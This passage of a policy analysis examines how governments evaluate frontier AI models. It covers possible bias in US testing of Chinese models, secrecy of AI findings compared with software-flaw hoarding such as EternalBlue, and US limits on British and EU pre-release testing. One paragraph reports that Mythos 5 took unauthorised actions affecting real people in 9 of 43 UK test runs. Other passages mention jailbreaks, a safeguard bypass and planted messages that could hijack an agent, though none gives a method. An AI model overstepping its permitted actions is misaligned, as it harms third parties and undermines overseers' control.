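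The effort an evaluator puts into a test is harder to see from outside. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 out of 16, worse than the version it replaced. Staff checked the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted its work to the scoring tool. They changed three settings that governed how the test passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34, 日本時事新聞 reports. Nobody suspects Japan of wanting to flatter a Chinese model or hide its dangers, but an evaluator who did want to hide them could have published the first result while still describing the method accurately.

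CAISI seems to have made a real effort with GLM-5.2. It used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics tests (scores were 5–10% lower without it) and reproduced two of the developer's own results. Even with equal effort, the same limit on computing power could hold back one model more than another, because UK AISI found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured ability.

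The choice of models to compare can also determine what a report appears to show. For its safeguard tests, CAISI ran Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their developers' filters, and ran the Chinese models without any added filters. This matches how people would use them, since anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without filters. But it partly measures the difference between closed and open release, which readers could easily mistake for a difference between American and Chinese developers. Testing an American open-weight model without added filters would help separate the two.

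The last step is framing, when someone writes the summary and the press release. Lutnick's statement is the clearest example, and the Kimi summary is a milder one. The GLM-5.2 report is much more restrained. It often uses "probably" and gives the model some credit for resisting hijacking.

Outsiders can check much more of this when the model is open-weight:

| Where bias can enter | Open-weight model | Closed model |
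|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Outsiders can test a model the evaluator ignored | Outsiders can test only the version on sale |
| Choice of tests | They can repeat public tests and add their own | They can do so within the developer's rules and filters |
| Effort | They can change the settings and see whether the score rises | They can't remove the filters or see most settings |
| Comparison set | They can run any other open-weight model the same way | They can't match conditions that only the evaluator had |
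| Framing | They can compare the summary with the results | They can do the same if the evaluator publishes results |

Private tests are a problem for evaluations of both domestic and foreign models. PortBench, CAISI's own software test, produced one of the largest gaps between American and Chinese models, and outsiders can't run it to check the result.

### What other evaluators found

Several organisations have tested GLM-5.3 and got fairly similar results. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai, which made the model, gave it 54.4% on ExploitBench. Japan's revised score is 52%, and CAISI's is 61%. CAISI's is probably higher because it counted the best of three attempts, whereas Japan generally allowed one. CAISI, an American institute, credited a Chinese model with more ability than its maker did, which is hard to reconcile with a habit of underrating Chinese models. CAISI could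 have wanted to exaggerate the danger, but the Japanese and Chinese scores are close enough to its own to suggest that any exaggeration was small.

In different tests by Irregular, a private security firm, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This result supports CAISI's ranking of the model.

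UK AISI and CAISI also give overlapping estimates of how far Chinese models lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. That gap is at the low end of the British range, the end more favorable to the Chinese model.

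A sharper check is to see how two evaluators scored the same pair of models, one American and one Chinese. Japan and the United States both ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8:

| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Opus 4.8 (American) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 32.6% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | 38.1% |

CAISI and Japan almost agree on the Chinese model, but CAISI scores the American one, Opus, 5.5 points higher than Japan does. CAISI tested Opus with its outer filters switched off, while Japan may have had only the public version, which can block hacking tasks. This is a more likely explanation for the gap than home bias, though home bias could also produce it. Small differences in method also move these scores. The joint report on Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gives GLM-5.2 24% on the same benchmark. Japan could settle the matter only by testing the version of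 Opus that CAISI had, which would require Anthropic's consent.

### Bias or easier access?

Easier access probably explains much of the attention to Chinese models. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot release their leading models as open weights, so an institute can criticise one without risking its access to the next. Open weights also allowed Japan's institute, Irregular and Anthropic to examine GLM-5.3 within weeks of one another.

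Lack of access doesn't explain the US institute's silence about American models. CAISI already had the models, some with filters removed, and had tested them. UK AISI also depends on the goodwill of Anthropic and OpenAI, yet it publishes evaluations of their models. The American agreements may restrict publication more than the British ones.

OpenAI's gpt-oss helps separate the effect of nationality from that of access, because it is both American and open-weight. CAISI compared DeepSeek and Kimi against it but never published a separate assessment of it, although by CAISI's own figures people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often in its first month as they had DeepSeek's R1. One model is weak evidence, and the fact that gpt-oss was weaker than GPT-5 may explain the omission. But CAISI assessed R1 even though it wasn't at the frontier by September 2025 either.

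The charge of bias is therefore strong for the choice of models, part of which the government has openly ordered. It is fairly strong for the framing of the 2025 reports and weaker for that of the 2026 reports. Other evaluators can check CAISI's measurements only on open-weight models, where their results mostly support CAISI's. A state that relies on CAISI can reasonably use its figures on GLM-5.3, but it shouldn't take the absence of a similar report on an American model as a sign that the model is safe.

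## Would a government withhold what its AI evaluators find?

Governments have kept software flaws secret while people in other countries kept using the software. Since June 2026 the US government has also kept its tests of American AI models largely to itself. Nobody has publicly shown that an evaluator found a specific danger in a model and hid it from those at risk. How likely an evaluator is to do this depends on what it finds, because a government's reason for hiding a flaw in Windows differs from its reason for hiding a chatbot's general skill at hacking.

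### How Washington decides whether to reveal a software flaw

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. An intelligence agency that finds one can tell the maker, which protects every user, or use it to break into a target's computers, which leaves every user exposed. The United States decides through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An early version, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), carried the marking "SECRET//NOFORN", which bars foreigners from reading it. The first Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It works like this:

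1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). It describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement among themselves, the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. A losing agency can appeal to the National Security Council.
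4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Ten bodies sit on the board: the White House budget office, the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. They consider how widely people use the flawed product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether the maker can fix it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations. The charter favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

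No member of the board represents people in other countries. The State Department can raise their interests, and foreign users count towards how widely a product is used. But the charter's question about international partners is how American foreign relations would suffer if others learned that Washington had known.

An agreement with a foreign government or a private seller can also prevent disclosure, as can a "sensitive operation". In these two exceptions, the agency reports the flaw to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many such flaws there are. The details are in a classified annex.

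The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the software flaws that went through its internal review. According to the first official count under the newer process, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. The government didn't reveal how many it still held. In January 2020 the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, so the government does sometimes give up valuable secrets.

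### Britain and China

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws in 2018. Experts from the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, review each flaw and refer hard cases to a board with members from other departments. They start by assuming that disclosure serves the national interest, and they review any flaw they keep secret at least once a year. A judicial watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, oversees the process.

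Under one of Britain's exceptions, GCHQ doesn't review a flaw that an international partner has already considered under a similar process and then shared. If the NSA withholds a flaw but tells GCHQ about it, Britain doesn't have to decide for itself whether to warn anyone. A relying state might think that both governments had considered the question when only the United States had.

Since September 2021, China has required the maker of a network product to report a security flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it. Researchers may not give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the industry ministry reach the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese spy agency.

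In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a flaw in the software Log4j to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw. The engineer's report let the foundation fix software used all over the world, including in China.

The American, British and Chinese governments all put their own interests first, but they differ in how they learn of flaws. The American and British agencies decide what to do with flaws they find or acquire. The Chinese state is also notified of flaws that companies find, before most users know about them.

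### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA found a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. According to the Washington Post, the agency used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The agency then warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

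On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts, so a secret that Washington had kept for its own purposes ended up hurting one of its closest allies. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya used the same tool, among others, to spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House put at over $10 billion. Both governments blamed Russia.

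The NSA isn't solely to blame, because many users still hadn't installed Microsoft's fix when WannaCry struck, almost two months after it became available. But an earlier warning would have given them years, and the agency warned Microsoft only when it had reason to fear that it had lost control of the tool. The White House published its charter that November amid growing concern about such hoarding (The Washington Times, 2017).

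### How often do others find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret is less risky if nobody else is likely to find it. Two 2017 studies estimated that likelihood. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 exploits for zero-day flaws that a private group had collected over 14 years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws per year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined records of more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It estimated that a second person independently found 15–20% of them within a year.

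If the yearly rate stayed constant, RAND's figure would give a 25% chance of rediscovery after five years (1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25), compared with 56–67% for the higher range.

RAND and Herr and colleagues studied different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from specialists who wanted flaws that would stay hidden. RAND could detect a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed a Russian agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. Its estimate is therefore probably too low. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many people search with similar tools, often for a reward, so their flaws were probably easier to find than those an intelligence agency would keep. A government's stockpile is likely closer to RAND's sample, although RAND had data from only one group.

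Neither estimate accounts for today's AI. People used to find flaws slowly, by hand, so two searchers could easily look in different places. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the effects of Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that AI is replacing this sparse search with a dense one. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates the first unknown flaw found by an AI model to 2024, and reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found over 500 in early 2026. If many people run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws.

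Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the security company Aisle also reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller public models. Aisle worked from Anthropic's accounts, so its task was easier than finding the flaws from scratch. Still, a government that withholds a flaw today will probably have less time before someone else finds it than the NSA had with EternalBlue.

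### What Washington has kept secret about AI

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The process doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention sharing them with other governments.

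The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a covered model up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, who get time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the same model. This could protect an American power company well without helping a Kenyan one.

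A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, says the instruction followed growing concern that criminals could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing for the government. The previous month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had removed details of CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

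Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued from American interests, saying that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's reports steer companies away from unsafe Chinese models. He didn't mention foreign governments that use CAISI's work. The pause wasn't total, since CAISI has kept reporting on Chinese models.

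The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework itself wasn't, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment, and Britain didn't respond.

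The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. The group's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products that would affect "economies and governments abroad as well". The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as "very partly" revealed.

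On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to Protect Democracy's narrowed request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the records. The index includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and 28 messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government said it had drawn the partners from companies' confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

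The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption that covers only properly classified information. This seems to conflict with the August report that the framework wasn't classified. Officials may have classified it later, or the report may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

American experts can't check the classified process either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. This would give the US government a second opinion but wouldn't let foreign governments see any more than they do now.

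### Three kinds of finding

The software precedent fits some AI findings much better than others.

| Finding | Who may gain from secrecy | Who stays exposed abroad | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that the model can exploit | Intelligence agencies that could use it | Everyone who uses the software | The software's maker can fix it |
| A weakness in the model's safeguards | The developer, and sometimes intelligence agencies | Victims of misuse, and organisations that use the model | The developer can fix a closed model, but not copies people have downloaded |
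| A high level of general ability | The home government, which gets time to prepare, and the developer, which avoids bad publicity | Anyone an attacker could target with the model | Defenders can prepare, and governments can restrict the model |

If a model the NSA is testing finds an unknown flaw in Windows, the government must choose whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret, the same choice it faced with EternalBlue. The 2017 charter appears to cover this case, since it applies whenever the government learns of a new flaw. The executive order also created a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to check flaws and coordinate repairs. The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that Gold Eagle will use Mythos and other closed models to look for flaws.

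Gold Eagle exists to get flaws fixed, which gives other countries some reassurance, because a fix for Windows, for example, normally goes to users everywhere. But it promises its information to "defenders across the federal government and the private sector", according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*, so American organisations may learn of a danger before foreign ones do. No public document appears to explain when a flaw goes to Gold Eagle and when it goes to the Equities Review Board.

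Whether a government would withhold a flaw in a model's safeguards depends on the flaw. A spy agency gains little by keeping an ordinary jailbreak secret, since the US government can get versions of some models without safeguards. The developer would like to fix the problem quietly, and telling the developer usually protects people abroad as well. UK AISI already works this way with OpenAI and Anthropic. But if a foreign ministry let an American AI agent read its email, a planted message that could hijack the agent would be as useful to a spy agency as a flaw in the ministry's operating system, and the agency would be similarly tempted to keep it secret. There is no public evidence that any agency has withheld such a weakness.

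The software precedent applies least well to findings about a model's general abilities. If a model can break into a company's network without human help, there is no software maker to notify and no patch to install, so the government has to decide whether to warn people. Attackers would learn very little from a warning, while hospitals and banks would know to strengthen their defences now. Secrecy would mostly give Washington time to protect American systems first, or to use the model against other countries before they understand what it can do.

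That head start is often short. Relying states learned about Mythos in time from Anthropic and UK AISI, without any American government report. They might not learn in time if a developer used a model internally and never announced it, or if both the developer and Britain agreed to keep quiet.

EternalBlue also shows that an agency can lose control of a vulnerability it keeps secret. Criminals would like to steal an institute's collection of working jailbreaks. If the institute promptly reports the jailbreaks to the developer, stolen copies will soon be worth much less.

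### The case for secrecy

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the 2017 charter came out, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws secret to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). This secrecy can also benefit other countries, for example when an American agency uses a secret flaw to uncover a terrorist plot in Europe.

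An AI evaluator also has good reasons to keep some things secret, such as the test questions and working jailbreaks that Canada's institute would withhold. The exact threshold for a covered model needs to be secret too, because a developer that knew it might adjust a model to score just below it. These reasons support keeping the American tests and thresholds secret.

They give much less support to hiding the framework. A rule about how long the government may hold a model, or who may qualify as a trusted partner, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Parts of the framework may describe how the government protects models from theft, and officials could reasonably remove those, but they said they couldn't separate out any part for release. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this benefits the large companies, which have read the rules, while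 most open-source developers haven't.

A government can also warn its allies privately, and this may be happening. The American and British institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, and they published a joint report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 after the June pause began. Private warnings can include details too dangerous to publish, so they may serve Britain better than a published report.

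They do much less for countries outside the alliance. Governments usually share intelligence on the condition that the recipient won't pass it on without permission. If its American partner told UK AISI about a danger, UK AISI might therefore be unable to warn Kenya. Kenya belongs to the same international network of evaluators as both institutes, but the network's public commitments don't require either one to warn it.

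### What can a relying state learn from silence?

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if buyers know a seller has information, and the seller can prove it at no cost, the buyers should treat silence as bad news. A seller with a decent product will then disclose this so that buyers don't mistake it for a terrible one. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning can fail when buyers don't know whether the seller has any information. Similarly, a relying state often doesn't know whether the foreign institute has tested the model.

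Even when it does know, it needs to know the institute's habits. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. The institute publishes 90% of its reassuring results but only 30% of its alarming ones. Silence after a test would then raise the probability of danger to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%.

But if the institute publishes nothing about any model, silence is equally likely whether the model is safe or dangerous, and the estimate should stay at 20%. The US institute's silence about American models is now close to this case, so a foreign official shouldn't treat it as a sign of either safety or danger. UK AISI publishes more often, so its silence about a model it is known to have tested is a little more informative, though it also has innocent reasons not to publish.

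Officials who try to infer an evaluator's findings from its government's actions can be misled. When Washington restricted Mythos and Fable in June, they might have suspected alarming test results, but Transformer reported that CAISI's tests had little to do with the restriction.

An institute could make its silence more informative without revealing anything dangerous. It could list the models it has tested, with dates, and mark those for which it is withholding a finding. It could also set a deadline for disclosure. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Publishing a jailbreak on a fixed deadline would be risky if nobody can fix it, but an institute could promise that within 90 days it would either publish a general warning or privately tell affected governments that the jailbreak exists.

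## Can a developer's home state stop other governments from testing?

A home state can stop foreign governments from testing its firms' closed models, and the United States did so in 2026. In June it used export law to cut off all foreign users, including testers, from two Anthropic models. By September it was simply asking developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had finished. It lifted the June ban within weeks and reportedly dropped the September request in October. The European Union has legal powers to demand access, but it doesn't appear to have used them, and they don't cover models that firms haven't yet released in Europe.

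### How Britain lost its access and got it back

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said the model was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include international partners (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Cabinet Office did not address the missing test, saying only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that same week, so it still had access to at least one American developer's models.

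A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House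 didn't reply.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged on the record that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, but the reason is less certain. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic launched the model on September 1, so either the request came earlier than Butcher suggests or Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back.

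On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times. No named American official seems to have confirmed the request or its reversal.

The Telegraph listed Google DeepMind among the developers whose unreleased models the institute could test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the Telegraph was right, Britain had needed Washington's consent to test models from a London-based laboratory, presumably because its parent company is American.

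### When testing first means testing alone

The American explanation seems reasonable. UK AISI often gets a more dangerous version of a model than customers do. The version of Mythos 5 it tested earlier in 2026 lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A government might well want to fix its own networks before anyone abroad gets a tool like that. In 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. A cautious American official could have seen this as a reason to limit foreign testing, though none of the reports says that anyone in Washington did.

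A request to wait can amount to a ban on testing before launch. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model 30 days after finishing it, and American testers go first. If they take 25 days, British testers have five, and if they take all 30, the British can test the model only after launch. British observers feared that reviews of frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington", as Ruberry (2026) put it in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

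The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Once a model is on sale, UK AISI can test it as any customer could, but it can't find flaws before launch that way or see what the model does without its safeguards.

If Britain had no time to test, American customers would also lose out, because they would be using models whose weaknesses a better-staffed institute might have caught.

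### How an export licence can stop a test

Nobody has pointed to a law that required the companies to honour the September request. But the companies knew what the government could do if they refused, because the government had already done it in June.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter cutting off foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to the University of Surrey, the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*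 (2026). The June ban is therefore much better documented than the September request.

The ban made no exception for allied governments' testers. In the weeks before it, UK AISI had spent time attacking Fable's safeguards at Anthropic's invitation. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

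Kim (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that the letter warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Officials had acted after an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Even if the government was right about the danger, stopping UK AISI from studying it did nothing to keep Fable from Russian military intelligence.

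The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends these letters to stop chip firms from selling to specific Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department's authority probably came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and calls the breadth of the order unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement also covered re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Keeping a copy of the model on a server in Frankfurt would therefore not have helped European testers.

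It is unclear whether the law reaches this far. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export rules assume that something crosses a border. A foreigner who uses Claude sends it a question and gets an answer, but the model usually stays on an American server. The rules also treat giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", but using a model is not obviously the same as learning how to build one. A critic quoted by Gizmodo said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products". Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

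The government lifted the ban in stages. On 26 June it let approved American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 began returning to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it released current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

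Those terms may explain why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 in September while OpenAI let Britain test Astra. Anthropic had just promised to cooperate on future releases and could lose its foreign customers again, so it had good reason to treat a White House request as an instruction.

OpenAI had faced similar pressure, though. In late June two White House offices, including the national cyber director's, asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied and said publicly that the government had asked it to. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June ban is now an implicit threat behind every such request. That point is hard to dispute, because OpenAI limited its model two weeks after Anthropic lost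 two models. However, the think tank is a frequent critic of President Trump, whose June executive order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives a government outside the home state a legal right to test. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and can do four things:

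1. It can request information, including the developer's technical documents and the results of its own safety tests.
2. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
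3. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU.
4. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026. As of December, there appears to be no public case of it using them to evaluate a model, though it could have requested information privately. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September through months of talks but still couldn't test Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

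The Act wouldn't have given Europe the access that Britain lost. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission can't use it to compel pre-release access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code under which they send the AI Office a safety report before releasing a model in the EU, but officials reading that report still rely on the developer's own tests. The Act probably didn't cover Mythos 5.1 at launch, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. The US government can therefore keep a model from European testers by preventing its release in Europe.

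Most companies would obey an American ban even if their model were already on sale in Europe, and would withdraw the model from Europe if necessary. Refusing the Commission access could lead to a large fine, but granting it without a licence could expose the developer's staff to prosecution under American export law, which allows prison sentences of up to 20 years.

The EU's powers are more useful when the developer itself refuses to allow testing. An EU evaluator has less reason than a UK one to soften a report for fear that the company will deny it the next model, at least after that model goes on sale.

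### What this means for countries that rely on Britain

Norway might prefer UK AISI's report on an OpenAI model to an American one, because Britain has less at stake in OpenAI's success. But the US government can decide whether UK AISI gets to test the model. It is most likely to withhold the models it considers most dangerous, which are the ones Norway would most want an outside opinion on.

Dependence on Washington may give UK AISI another reason for caution. If a British minister has just persuaded the White House to restore access, the institute's staff may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the White House. There is no sign that this has happened, though the institute's most awkward disclosures of 2026 concerned Anthropic and the institute's own testing, not the US government.

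Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks Britain's access won't last. In September he wrote that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal suggests he was too pessimistic about how soon Britain would lose access, but it doesn't make that access more secure. Britain reportedly regained access after its AI minister lobbied for it. As a close ally with an unusually capable institute, Britain had much more to bargain with than Kenya's institute would have had.

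The University of Surrey advises countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of depending on commercial contracts. The British and American institutes already had an agreement to cooperate on testing, but it didn't prevent the September request. A useful guarantee would have to bind the White House and set a minimum time for foreign testing before a launch. If Norway ever wrote British test results into its rules, it would also need to decide how to treat a model that UK AISI couldn't access, for example as untested.

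### Why open-weight models are different

Once a developer has published a model's weights, its home state can't stop foreigners from testing them. Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far been exempt from American export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The Trump administration's pre-release review also applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). A home state could still stop a firm from publishing its next model's weights, but it can't take back the copies that UK AISI or Japan's institute has already downloaded.

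Testing only open models delays results. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, said in June 2026 that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading closed ones. With that lag, a country that could test only open models would have had to wait until the autumn to do its own measurements of the hacking abilities that UK AISI had found in Mythos in April.

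## When does relying on foreign judgement become harmful dependence?

Relying on a foreign evaluator, even an unbiased one, does harm when a state can't check the findings, has no alternative, has no say in what the evaluator tests and can't stop relying on it. The closest older case is the sovereign credit rating, a private agency's grade of how likely a government is to repay its debts. African governments have complained for years that foreign agencies misjudge them. Research shows that agencies favour their home countries, but there is little evidence that they separately penalise African states. The best-known estimate of what ratings cost Africa is also weaker than it sounds.

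### When it makes sense to trust an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observed that he believed countless things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having any evidence of his own. He could imagine collecting the evidence for a few of them, as Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, but nobody has the time or ability to do this for everything. Hardwig thought it could still be rational to hold such beliefs. Applied to an AI test, his argument runs:

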